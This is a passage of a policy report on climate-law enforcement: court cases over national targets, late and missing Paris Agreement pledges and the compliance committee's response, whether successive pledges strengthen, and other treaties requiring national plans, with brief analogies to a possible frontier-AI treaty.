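The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act 2008 limits emissions in five-year carbon budgets and obliges ministers to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet them. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy, and the High Court found it unlawful in July 2022. The quantified policies added up to about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the 2033 to 2037 budget, and officials had not given the minister enough information to judge whether the remaining cuts would be achieved. The government published a new plan in March 2023. The High Court found that plan unlawful in May 2024 because the minister had assumed that every policy would achieve its full emissions cuts without knowing how likely that was. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

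Neither country's judges chose a target or a policy, but they made it harder for a government to file a document that only looked like a plan. This is the domestic version of the International Court's objection to filing as a formality, and it seems easier to apply because the statute sets out the plan's purpose.

### A pledge weaker than the last one

Mexico is the only one of these countries where a court acted directly on an NDC. Its 2016 pledge promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 22 per cent below their projected level by 2030. Its 2020 pledge kept the percentage but raised the projection from 973 to 991 million tonnes, which allowed it to emit about 14 million tonnes more in 2030. Mexico also dropped an earlier commitment on when emissions would peak.

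Greenpeace Mexico argued that this violated the Mexican constitution, under which the state may not reduce the protection of rights it has already granted, including the right to a healthy environment. In 2021 an appeal court in Mexico City suspended the new pledge while the case went on, which put the old one back into force. Mexico filed another pledge in November 2022, with a 35 per cent cut. The suspension was only an interim order, and the 2022 pledge may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with the lawsuit. Still, the case showed that a domestic judge could apply progression by comparing the old and new pledges.

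### Claims that failed

Sarah Thomson, a law student, challenged the 2030 target that New Zealand had filed for the Paris Agreement, a 30 per cent cut in emissions from 2005 levels. In November 2017 the High Court held that it could review the decision but found no error in how ministers had made it, so the target stood. The judge thought that the minister should have considered revising the separate 2050 target after new scientific findings, but she made no order because a newly elected government had already promised a stronger target.

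Other claims were less successful. On the day of its Swiss ruling, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a case by six young people from Portugal against 33 states, because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts and the other 32 states had no jurisdiction over them. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that ministers' statements of commitment to the Paris Agreement were not "government policy" that planners had to take into account when approving a new runway at Heathrow. A Brazilian court used the 1.5°C goal to require climate assessments in the licensing of coal plants, but Rajamani notes that a higher court has since overturned the decision, pending a ruling on the merits.

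In 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. The Court of Appeal accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but annulled the order in 2024 because it found too little agreement on a percentage for a single company.

Mayer writes that several courts outside the Netherlands have dismissed claims like Urgenda's, often on the ground that defining such targets is not a judge's job. The Brussels Court of Appeal was among the exceptions, and in November 2023 it ordered a 55 per cent cut by 2030. The well-known victories show that enforcement is possible under certain laws, but not how likely it would be in a state picked at random. Rajamani puts the number of climate cases filed around the world at about 2,500, of which only a handful produced an order on a national target. Claimants choose countries where the law favours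 them and they expect the government to obey, which helps explain why the Netherlands appears so often. A government whose climate policy is sound, or whose courts are weak, may never face a case.

### Whether the judges were setting policy

The objection that judges have no mandate to make climate policy came up in nearly all these cases. After the Bonaire judgment, Vermeer (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, asked the Dutch government about the court's independence and whether climate rules should always involve a broad weighing of interests. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Hof laat Greenpeace de Klimaatwet dicteren*, an opinion piece hostile to the ruling, quotes the brief in which the State's lawyers called the order an impermissible command to legislate, since lawmaking has to weigh the interests of people who were not in the courtroom. The lawyers also argued that changing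 a statute usually takes 18 to 30 months, so the new targets could be law before the appeal ends, and the State would need another statute to remove them even if it won.

The District Court had tried to answer the constitutional argument in advance. Dutch judges must set aside legislation that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone, so they can't avoid political subjects altogether. They may not order parliament to enact a law with particular content, but they may order the State to reach a particular objective and leave the means open. For this reason the court rejected Greenpeace's net-zero dates. It added that it was only ordering the State to comply with obligations the State had already undertaken.

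This answer works well for the German, Irish and British cases, where the standard came from the legislature's own act. It works less well for Bonaire, where the court ordered the State to put absolute, economy-wide targets with intermediate steps into legislation. The State still chooses the figures, but the order settles much of the content. The obligations "already undertaken" also include conference decisions that governments had accepted partly because they thought them non-binding.

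De Jong and van Asselt see the Bonaire order as a kind of dialogue, in which the court rejects the existing targets, the State sets new ones, and a court can review the State's reasons if someone objects. It is unclear what happens if the new targets are also too weak. A court enforcing the judgment could not impose a figure, because the claim for a specific figure has already failed. Their Verfassungsblog article also describes a possible spiral, in which governments ignore orders, judges respond with stricter ones, and politicians become less willing to obey.

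### What the successful claims had, and what an AI policy would have

| Case | Law or right the court applied | Target it could measure against | Claimant | What the court objected to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda | Convention rights, applied by Dutch courts | 25 per cent by 2020, from climate science | Foundation | Target too low |
| KlimaSeniorinnen | Article 8 of the Convention | Switzerland's 2020 target | Association | Missed target and gaps in the law |
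| Bonaire | Article 8 and the ban on discrimination | Dutch targets for 2030 and 2050 | Greenpeace | Non-binding target, missing years, no plan for the island |
| Neubauer | German constitution | 55 per cent by 2030 | Mostly young people | No path after 2030 |
| South Korea | Korean constitution | 40 per cent by 2030 | Children and young people | Nothing for 2031 to 2049 |
| Ireland | 2015 climate act | A general goal for 2050 | Campaign group | Vague plan |
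| United Kingdom | 2008 climate act | Carbon budgets | Campaign groups | No proper basis for expecting the plan to work |
| Mexico | Constitutional rule against regression | The 2016 pledge | Greenpeace Mexico | Pledge weaker than the last |

All eight claimants had standing (the right to bring the case) and a domestic law or right to rely on. Seven also had a specific figure to cite. Ireland is the partial exception, because its statute required a specific plan and the court could find the plan vague without comparing it to a figure. The New Zealand case shows that these conditions don't guarantee success. Courts have been much more willing to reject a missing or unexplained target than a low one. Of the eight, only the Dutch courts in *Urgenda* replaced a government's figure with their own.

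A national frontier-AI policy that a government wrote only because a treaty required it might meet none of these conditions. In the United Kingdom, for example, a treaty creates no rights in domestic courts until Parliament legislates. If a national statute required the policy and listed what it must achieve, claimants could try the Irish and British route, which looks the most promising because it doesn't require proof of harm. No climate ruling shows how a court would treat such a statute for AI. Enforcement against AI developers is a separate matter.

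Human rights law would be a harder route for AI claims. The European Court of Human Rights relaxed its usual rules on causation for climate change because the science was well established and governments had repeatedly acknowledged the danger. It also made an exception for climate cases that allowed associations to complain on behalf of others. A claimant who feared a catastrophic AI accident would have much less agreed evidence and couldn't assume that the exception would apply.

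Even without a numerical goal, some commitments in an AI policy would be fairly easy to check, such as a promise to test every model above a certain size before release or to open a testing institute by a given date. Mayer's proposal for climate pledges may also apply to AI. He suggests that courts can treat "highest possible ambition" as a standard of internal consistency and compare a state's pledge with what the state itself says is possible. A judge could similarly ask why a government that describes an AI risk as severe plans to do nothing about it.

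Governments could avoid this sort of review by putting fewer specific requirements in their laws. The Irish plan could be challenged for vagueness only because parliament had required it to be specific, so ministers who expect to be sued over an AI policy have a reason to keep such requirements out of the statute.

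## Late, missing and empty submissions under the Paris Agreement

Lawyers disagree about how far the content of a climate pledge, or nationally determined contribution (NDC), binds a state, but almost all accept that the state must file one. The latest round of NDCs was due on 10 February 2025, and about 90% of parties missed the deadline. By October 2026, about 30 of the 194 parties still had not filed a new NDC. States were more punctual with the reports on emissions and progress that they must submit every two years. Most parties eventually filed both documents, so how well states comply with the binding procedures depends largely on how much a late document counts.

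### Pledges due in February 2025

Published figures for how many states met the deadline range from 10 to 15. An AFP report in International Business Times, *Almost All Nations Miss UN Deadline For New Climate Targets*, gave 10, based on a UN database. Dunne (2025), *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 by the evening of the deadline and listed them, including Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States and Zimbabwe. Hindustan Times' *Cause and effect* reported that the count in another database had since reached 15.

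According to the compliance committee (PAICC)'s *Report of the 13th meeting* (2025), 171 of the 195 parties had no new NDC on 4 April and six had filed late, which leaves 18 on time. This is probably the best figure, because the committee works from the secretariat's registry data. It may be a slightly broader count than Dunne's, which covered pledges for 2035. On dates, the committee required only that a new NDC come after the first global stocktake ended in December 2023.

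| Date | New NDCs filed | Still missing | Parties to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 18 | 177 | 195 |
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | 171 | 195 |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 163 | 195 |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 130 | 195 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 55 | 194 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 45 | 194 |
| August 2026 | 154 | 40 | 194 |
| October 2026 | about 164 | about 30 | 194 |

The August figure is the number of NDCs in a UN summary that Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) describes. The October figure is approximate and comes from UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays the specialist outlet Climate Home News. The United States had filed an NDC before it left the treaty, so its departure reduced both the number of parties and the number of filings by one.

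Counting parties rather than documents exaggerates both how many NDCs were missing and how many were filed later. The European Union files one NDC for itself and its 27 members, and all 28 are parties. That one NDC therefore probably accounts for 28 of the 75 filings counted between October 2025 and March 2026, and for 28 of the 171 counted as missing in April 2025.

Dunne calculates that the states that missed the deadline produced 83 per cent of global emissions. At the end of September 2025 nine members of the G20 group of large economies, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, had still not filed pledges, and neither had the EU. Together they produced half of the world's emissions, according to the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, in Scoop's *COP30*.

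Most states were also late in the previous round, when only five met the February 2020 deadline. The Covid-19 pandemic, which Dunne mentions, may explain why so many pledges were delayed until 2021, but it had barely begun when the deadline passed.

The UN did little to hold governments to the 2025 deadline. Four days before it, Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, said that "taking a bit more time" over the plans made sense, and asked for them by September, when his staff could still include them in a summary for the November conference in Belém. Most governments missed that date too. IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs* (2025) notes that the 64 pledges in the summary covered only about 30 per cent of 2019 emissions, and the UN had to model the missing pledges to estimate where global emissions were heading.

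Jennifer Bansard, a climate policy expert, told the Hindustan Times that September mattered much more than February, because pledges filed by then could still inform the conference. *NDCs*, a commentary from the think tank E3G, puts more weight on the original February date. Pledges are due well before a conference so that other governments have time to understand them. China filed a week before the Belém conference opened, which left other governments almost no time to ask about its missing base year.

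### Transparency reports due in December 2024

The first biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. The committee counts the 75 parties that are least developed countries or small island states separately, because they may report when they choose. The other 120, or 119 since the United States left, must report every two years.

| Date | Obliged parties with all reports filed | Obliged parties with something missing | Least developed and small island states that had reported |
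|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 (deadline) | 72 | 48 | 13 |
| 4 April 2025 | 83 | 37 | 14 |
| 18 July 2025 | 87 | 33 | 16 |
| 2 October 2025 | 92 | 28 | 17 |
| 27 March 2026 | 104 | 15 | 26 |
| 10 July 2026 | 105 | 14 | 28 |

The first row is again calculated by subtraction, because 11 parties filed between the deadline and the April meeting. The later rows come from PAICC's *Report of the 14th meeting* (2025), *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025), *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), which also contain the NDC counts from July 2025 to July 2026.

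Of the 195 parties, 85 submitted their reports on time, compared with 18 for NDCs. One would expect the reverse from the legal texts, because the deadline for NDCs has the firmer legal basis. A likely explanation is that technical officials can compile an emissions inventory, which many states had practised for years under the 1992 convention, while a target for 2035 needs agreement between ministries and often a cabinet decision.

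Comparing the two groups in the table gives a rough test of whether obligation matters. By July 2026, 88 per cent of the obliged parties had filed everything, and 37 per cent of those with a choice had reported. However, the states with a choice have it because they are mostly poorer or smaller. The gap therefore reflects both obligation and capacity, and their effects can't be separated from the available records.

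The later steps have also fallen behind, and governments are only partly responsible. By July 2026 only 49 parties had attended the compulsory session where other governments question them, and 108 will still be waiting after the November 2026 session. Experts had reviewed 84 reports, and the committee stressed that the reviews needed enough funding. A state can't avoid the questioning by withholding its report, because after twelve months the secretariat arranges for it to take part without one.

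### What the compliance committee may do

The committee can open a case on its own initiative when a party has failed to file and maintain an NDC, submit a mandatory report, take part in the questioning session or, if it is a developed state, file information on the climate finance it expects to provide. If a party's reporting departs seriously and repeatedly from the rules, the committee may take the matter up only with that party's consent. A state can also refer itself. When many states share a problem, the committee may bring it to the annual meeting of the parties.

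The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can't fine anyone or suspend a party's rights, and it has told states that it has no power to move a deadline. The committee reaffirms its "non-adversarial and non-punitive nature" in UN Climate Change's news article *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

In April 2025 the committee opened 208 cases, 171 about NDCs and 37 about reports. A state that owed both documents had two cases. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026) incorrectly gives the figure as 208 parties, but the treaty had only 195.

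The committee wrote to each party and gave it until 22 September to explain. PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) records that by October the committee had received replies about NDCs on behalf of 86 parties and had consulted four parties at their request. It held these meetings online because there was no money for travel. More than 45 parties had not replied. The committee sent reminders, but 28 parties had still not replied in March 2026.

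At that meeting the members discussed whether to name the silent states but could not agree. They disagreed again in July, when 12 of these states remained, and invited them to a consultation in September. UA.News reports that the members then decided to publish names, and that the annual report for 2026 named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. By then these were the only states that had neither filed nor answered. The committee described naming them as a way to encourage engagement and invited all three to a meeting in early 2027.

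The fall from twelve silent states to three is weak evidence that the prospect of being named worked. The number had already fallen from over 45 to 28 before the members first discussed naming anyone, and the nine states that dropped off the list had also just received a personal invitation. Naming also penalized states more for failing to reply than for failing to file a pledge. Argentina, Egypt and Vietnam had not filed new NDCs either, but the committee left them off the list, presumably because they had answered a letter. Journalists can already work out from the public registry who is missing, so the committee's list adds only official weight.

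### Documents that may not count as new pledges

A state can also file a submission that adds little. The treaty requires "successive" NDCs, but the committee's members disagree on what that means. Some think a new NDC must run beyond the end date of the current one. Others would accept one that goes further in some other way, and still others would accept a new NDC every five years that takes account of the stocktake.

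On the loosest of these readings, a government could put a new date on its pledge for 2030 and submit it again. The committee noted that a new NDC must draw on the stocktake, but the only consequence it stated was that the NDC must be more recent than the stocktake. It reported no case of a state resubmitting its old text, though Mexico's 2020 pledge, which a Mexican court suspended, was close to such a case. The committee would have had trouble taking similar action, because it may have to read a document's content to decide whether the document is a new pledge, and it is not allowed to judge that content.

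Some governments sent documents related to their NDCs to the registry without calling them NDCs or updates. The committee did not say how many there were. It advised the secretariat to ask each government whether the document was its next NDC, and to list anything else, with the government's consent, in a column for additional documents. This is sensible administration, but it lets a government decide whether it has met its duty by how it labels the document.

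The duty to "maintain" an NDC is even easier to meet. The committee considers it met if the registry holds a pledge from the party that covers the date of the committee's meeting. All 195 parties met it in July 2025, although 163 were late with their next pledge, because their earlier pledges still covered that date. In March 2026 one party did not meet it, but by July that party had filed a pledge for the current period. Most of the earlier pledges end in 2030, so most states that have not filed for 2035 do not yet have a gap. This may be one reason governments felt able to wait.

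### The reasons states gave

In their replies to the committee, governments reported shortages of money, data and staff. Some had waited for funds or for the institutions helping them write their plans. Others had no working emissions inventory, or had lost time to changes of government, slow procurement and long internal approvals. A few cited armed conflict, illegal occupation or genocide. In Sudan, civil war stopped work on a plan, according to *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026), an article in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling.

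These explanations are believable for many of the states concerned, and the committee responded with a guide to sources of help. They don't explain the larger emitters' delays well. EU officials told reporters that the bloc's procedures made the February date "basically impossible", although the EU had known about it for more than a year. Australia waited for its own election, partly because it was unsure what the American election would mean. Unnamed Indian officials said they were in "no hurry" and that their pledge would reflect disappointment with the finance deal at the 2024 conference. India filed between March and July 2026, more than a year late. It had the capacity to write a pledge and seems to have delayed as a form of complaint.

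The filing duty is an obligation of result, so none of these reasons removes the breach, except perhaps where war made filing impossible. The committee notes the reason without ruling on whether it is good, urges the party to file and keeps the case open.

### Weak duty or slow compliance

The argument that the duty is weak starts with the missed deadlines. Nine parties in ten missed the legal deadline, and two-thirds missed the softer one in September. AFP noted that filing late carries no penalty. Stiell himself, quoted by changemakr.asia, has said that "enforceability" is lacking and that enforcement is up to each country. A year and a half after the deadline, a quarter of the parties were still in breach, according to changemakr.asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026).

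On the other reading, the main point is that most states eventually filed. By July 2026, 77 per cent of parties had a new NDC and 88 per cent of the obliged parties had filed their reports. C2ES credits the committee with helping to bring in 106 NDCs. The committee's own meeting reports add up to 126 new filings since it opened its cases, but neither figure shows that its letters caused the filings. Only eight parties filed in the three months after the April meeting. The largest group filed between October and March, a period that included the Belém conference, and the EU and China had been preparing pledges for months. Governments seem to have worked towards the conference, where a missing pledge would be embarrassing, more than towards the legal deadline.

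Defenders of the duty have a harder time explaining the comparison with 2015. That year, more than 180 states submitted contributions without any duty to do so, whereas only about 164 had submitted twenty months after the deadline in the compulsory round. The first round had exceptional political attention, which can't be repeated every five years, and a third round without any duty might have gone much worse. But the record doesn't support the claim that making filing compulsory brought in more pledges than publicity alone.

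The duty to submit a plan changed how late and missing submissions were treated. In a voluntary system, nobody would have had grounds to write to North Korea about its missing plan or to call Argentina's delay a breach. The evidence suggests that states treat the obligation to file as real but the date as negotiable. A year's delay may do little harm when a pledge concerns emissions ten years ahead, but it would do more in a field where the subject of the pledge changes within months.

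The second transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. If the first reports were late mainly because the format was new, these should be more punctual. The next NDCs are due on 11 February 2030, and some members of the committee have already asked the parties to state that date clearly.

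## Whether successive pledges get stronger

Under Article 4.3, each new pledge is expected to go further than the last, and the International Court of Justice interprets that expectation as a duty. Under Article 4.11, a party "may at any time adjust" its existing pledge "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", so a government can strengthen its pledge without waiting for the next round. The clause does not mention lowering a pledge.

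Progression is measured only against a party's own earlier pledges. According to Mayer, the drafters considered and rejected a treaty that would have divided a global emissions budget among all parties and so given each state an outside standard. Without such a standard, a state that began with a very easy pledge can progress in small steps for decades, while a state that began with a hard one has less room to improve.

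### Brazil's changing baseline

Even comparing a state's pledge with its own earlier one can be difficult. In 2016 Brazil pledged to cut its emissions by 37 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and gave 43 per cent as an indicative figure for 2030. In December 2020 it confirmed the 43 per cent, but it used a newer inventory with a much higher figure for 2005 emissions, so the same percentage cut allowed higher emissions in 2030.

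| Version of the 2030 target | Cut from 2005 | Estimate of 2005 emissions | Emissions allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43% | about 2.1 billion tonnes | about 1.2 billion tonnes |
| 2020 | 43% | about 2.8 billion tonnes | about 1.6 billion tonnes |
| 2023 | 53% | about 2.6 billion tonnes | about 1.2 billion tonnes |

Brazil's 2020 pledge kept the same percentage cut but raised permitted emissions by a third. Brazil reversed most of that increase in 2022, and in 2023 a new government returned to the original tonnage, which now amounted to a 53 per cent cut. Mexico did something similar in the same month as Brazil's 2020 pledge by raising the projected emissions against which it measured its cut, until a court suspended the pledge.

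Critics who looked at tonnes saw Brazil's 2020 pledge as a regression, but Brazil could argue that it was no weaker. Countries should correct their inventories, and if the new method had raised the estimates for every year in the same proportion, a 43 per cent cut would have taken as much effort as before. If it raised the 2005 figure more than the recent ones, the target became easier. Brazil had also turned an indicative figure into a firm one, so a defender who looked at the percentage and the wording could see a small advance.

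Brazil now promises a cut of 59 to 67 per cent by 2035. World Energy Data's *Only 15 countries have met the latest Paris agreement deadline* compares this with the old figure of 43 per cent, but notes that the reductions are more modest against a more recent baseline. The 2023 figure of 53 per cent is the better comparison and makes the increase look much smaller. Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* adds that the pledge is unclear about land use, which matters greatly in a country with so much deforestation.

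Changes in the type of target also make successive pledges hard to compare. Nigeria used to promise a cut below its projected emissions and now promises 32.2 per cent below its 2018 level by 2035. The new target is easier to check, but comparing it with the old one requires an estimate of how fast Nigeria's emissions would have grown. Some AI developers have weakened their safety frameworks, but successive versions are even harder to compare than climate pledges because they have no common unit such as tonnes of emissions.

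Successive pledges also have later target years, and a later target should be lower if a state is cutting emissions at all. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covered the first 64 parties to file in the latest round, and estimated that their pledges would bring their 2035 emissions 6 per cent below the level they had previously promised for 2030. The World Resources Institute (WRI) notes that Japan and the United States set their targets along a straight line to net zero. Each new pledge on such a line is stronger than the last, even though the government has not changed its plans.

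### The record over three rounds

Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* compares new pledges with old ones for about 40 governments. It discounts pledges that look stronger on paper but would not reduce emissions beyond what current policies already achieve. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* calculates how fast energy emissions would change each year if governments kept their pledges.

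| Pledges | Climate Action Tracker's count | Yearly change in energy emissions (IEA) |
|---|---|---|
| First round, 2015–16 | No earlier pledge to compare | +0.6% |
| Updates to December 2021 | 23 stronger, 12 not | about −1% |
| Updates from 2022 to the November 2024 conference | 5 stronger, 37 not | No separate estimate |
| Latest round, mostly for 2035 | Not sorted by strength | +0.4%, or −0.3% with conditional pledges |

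The second round was clearly stronger than the first. Two-thirds of the governments that Climate Action Tracker assessed had raised their ambition, and the emissions trend implied by the pledges went from growth to decline. The count groups governments that repeated a pledge together with those that weakened it, so it can't show how common Brazil's case was.

The fall to 5 out of 42 looks worse than it was because the tracker seems to count the European Union's 27 members separately in that row and as one in the row above. It follows fewer than 42 governments in total. Without those 27, about a third of the governments that updated their pledges strengthened them. That is still a poor result, since governments had agreed to revisit their 2030 targets in that period. In mid-2025, Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on climate plans* found that none of the governments it tracks had strengthened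 its 2030 target in its new submission, although only 11 of the countries it assesses had filed by then. Article 4.11 lets a state strengthen its pledge at any time, but few seem to have used it.

The latest round of pledges is weaker than the second on the IEA's measure, partly because the IEA removed the American pledges when the United States left the treaty. Rich countries' pledges imply cuts of 5.5 per cent a year, but those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6 per cent, down from 2.7 per cent in the previous round.

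*What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), nevertheless reports a "decisive shift in ambition and quality". UNDP helps governments write these plans, so it has some stake in the answer, but the claim about quality has support. Among the first 64 parties to file, 89 per cent had a target for the whole economy, up from 81 per cent. The evidence for greater ambition is thinner. *The new NDCs for 2035*, from the Dutch government research agency PBL, assessed fourteen pledges. Eight matched the country's own net-zero target, and five matched at least one of the methods it considered for dividing the cuts needed for 1.5°C among countries. Climate Action Tracker rates only two of the latest pledges as compatible with 1.5°C.

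### What the pledges add up to

The UN's 2026 synthesis covers 127 new pledges from 154 parties, according to The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026). If governments carry them out, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below their 2019 level, or 9 per cent if poorer countries also receive the support that some pledges depend on. By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers cuts of 60 per cent necessary for 1.5°C and 37 per cent for 2°C, according to Geo News (2026).

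A year earlier, the UN had estimated a 10 per cent cut. Geo News gives two reasons why the estimated cut has since shrunk. The 2025 estimate still included the American pledge, and the UN had to model the many pledges that governments had not yet filed.

By a rough calculation, the American exit alone could explain the change. The United States produces about 10.6 per cent of world emissions, and its pledge to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from 2005 levels would have roughly halved what it emits today. If the UN replaced that pledge with an assumption of flat emissions, the projected world total for 2035 would rise by about five percentage points.

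The effect of the missing pledges is harder to determine. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), a November update, assumed either that parties without a 2035 target would hold their emissions constant or that they would move towards their long-term goals. Under the second assumption, a government with a distant net-zero promise and a modest plan for 2035 has lower projected emissions before it files the plan than after, although the secretariat found that the two assumptions gave similar totals. The update put the global cut at 12 per cent with emissions from land use and 7 per cent without them, so the choice of measure can change the figure as much as a year of new pledges. The drop from 10 to 6 per cent is therefore poor evidence that governments weakened their pledges.

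Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports a second UN estimate, by the UN Environment Programme, that current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 levels by 2035. Emissions have grown by about 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, so this is equivalent to a cut of roughly 7 to 11 per cent from 2019 levels, which is close to the synthesis estimate. The agency's scenario with the least overshoot of 1.5°C needs a 45 per cent cut from 2025 levels, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C.

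Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming in 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the latest round of pledges. It projects 2.7°C under existing policies, so the near-term pledges together would require little more than governments already do.

### What governments took from the stocktake

The 2023 global stocktake also listed actions for governments to include in their next pledges. In the 2026 synthesis, 90 per cent of parties say the stocktake informed their new pledges, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

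In *GST in NDCs*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues (2026) tested such statements against the texts of 75 pledges, covering about 81 per cent of world emissions. They used an AI tool to search the pledges for 14 of the stocktake's paragraphs on cutting emissions, then checked the results by hand against the originals. They recorded separately whether a pledge covered a topic and whether it credited the stocktake for it.

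Of the 75 pledges, 69 mentioned the stocktake and 53 drew on at least one of the 14 paragraphs. Forty-five pledges cited the paragraph on tripling renewable energy and doubling energy efficiency, more than cited any other. Only 32 cited the call to move away from fossil fuels, and 14 of those did so in general terms, without a policy or a target. Twenty cited the paragraph on coal, 14 cited the one on fossil fuel subsidies, and seven cited the request to revisit 2030 targets. China, Brazil and Indonesia left out the section in which a party explains how the stocktake informed its pledge.

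The study measures what governments wrote, which can overstate or understate the stocktake's influence. An official can add a reference to the stocktake to a plan that the cabinet approved years ago, and a government can follow the stocktake's advice without saying so. Of the 66 pledges that covered economy-wide targets, only 31 credited the stocktake, which Beuermann and colleagues take as a sign that countries were already moving toward such targets. They also found pledges that had strengthened the 2030 target without mentioning the stocktake. They leave open whether the stocktake changed anyone's ambition or "merely provided a new vocabulary for existing domestic plans".

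### Two American exits

Each American pledge was stronger on paper than the one before. The United States promised to cut emissions from 2005 levels by 26 to 28 per cent by 2025, then by 50 to 52 per cent by 2030, then by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. It has also left the treaty twice since making the first pledge.

President Trump announced the first US exit in June 2017. The treaty did not allow notice of withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's wait after notice, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020. President Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021. Trump began the second exit in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

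Article 4.11 played a part in the first US withdrawal. Some of Trump's advisers argued that it barred the United States from lowering its 2025 target, and that staying in the treaty with a weaker pledge would invite lawsuits. Bodansky and Biniaz replied that the treaty discourages a lower target but does not prohibit one. Their reading fits the text better, since the clause only grants a permission. But if the advisers had been right, a government could have lawfully promised less only by leaving. A ban on weaker pledges might therefore lose some members that a nonbinding expectation would keep. The episode is weak evidence for this, because Trump objected to much more than the target.

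The IEA treats the second American exit as abandoning both the 2021 and the 2024 pledges, though WRI expects the 2024 pledge to keep guiding some American states and cities. The treaty lost only one party, but that party produces about a tenth of world emissions, and Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets added 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming. No other state had followed by autumn 2026, but a treaty on frontier AI would be more vulnerable to such an exit because fewer countries matter in that field.

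### Whether the cycle causes the change

UN officials credit the treaty with large gains. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, says that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if governments carry out their current pledges. The COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft that failed in Antalya, makes the same comparison and adds that the agreement "is working". According to the November 2025 update, emissions were on course before the treaty to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035.

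That projected rise comes from three scenarios with little or no climate policy. Comparing them with today's pledges credits the treaty with every change since 2015, including the fall in the price of solar panels. Stiell himself says that more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects now generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since, but cheaper clean energy could explain that as well as the treaty could.

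The pledges give some support to both explanations. Governments took up the stocktake's advice on renewables, where costs have fallen, far more than its advice on coal or subsidies, where acting means confronting an industry or raising prices. Another reason, according to Beuermann and colleagues, is that the renewables paragraph contained a clear number. Elections also seem to matter. Brazil and the United States faced the same deadlines under successive governments and moved in opposite directions. Brazil also restored its 2030 target in 2023, when no new pledge was due.

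The best evidence that the cycle strengthens pledges is that governments strengthened theirs more often in the scheduled round of 2020 and 2021 than in the three years after it. A deadline may force a cabinet to decide, even if costs and politics determine what it decides. But that round also coincided with the United States rejoining the agreement and with many new net-zero promises, and the latest scheduled round did not bring a similar gain.

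Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers could find out when each government settled its target at home. If the figure was already in a national plan before the stocktake, as with China's goal for reusing livestock manure, the treaty probably only recorded it. They could also predict each country's emissions from energy prices, income and the party in power, and see whether its pledge goes further. Steel, cement and cattle would be useful test cases because clean alternatives there are still expensive, so falling costs couldn't explain a tighter target. Almost every state has joined the treaty, so there is no proper comparison group. The American exits can't serve as one because the elections that caused them also changed domestic policy.

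The second stocktake ends in 2028 and the next pledges are due in 2030. Anyone planning to run these tests would do best to record national plans and cost forecasts before 2028, since governments may rewrite their plans afterwards to match the stocktake's language.

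## National plans required by other treaties and by the UN Security Council

The Paris Agreement has no proper comparison group, but other regimes also call for national plans, and they differ in what they make binding. Three are treaties: the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), the Stockholm Convention (2001) on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and the Minamata Convention (2013) on mercury. The fourth is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

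| Regime | What the state must do | What the document must contain | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity, Article 6 | "Shall" develop a national plan | The convention's measures, where they are relevant to that state | All parties, looking at collective progress |
| Stockholm, Article 7 | "Shall" develop a plan, "endeavour to implement" it, file it within two years and update it | How the state will meet its treaty obligations | The conference of the parties, which receives the plans |
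| Minamata, Article 7 and Annex C | "Shall" develop and implement a plan for small-scale gold mining, file it within three years and then review progress every three years | A fixed list of elements, including the state's own reduction targets | The conference of the parties and a compliance committee |
| Resolution 1540 | "Shall" adopt and enforce laws; the Council only "calls upon" states to report and encourages plans | No set format | A committee of the Security Council and its experts |

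Under the Stockholm Convention and Resolution 1540, binding rules already set out what a state must do, and the state uses its national plan only to explain how it will do it. Under the biodiversity convention, and for small-scale gold mining, the state sets its own targets in the plan, much as it does in a Paris pledge.

### Biodiversity

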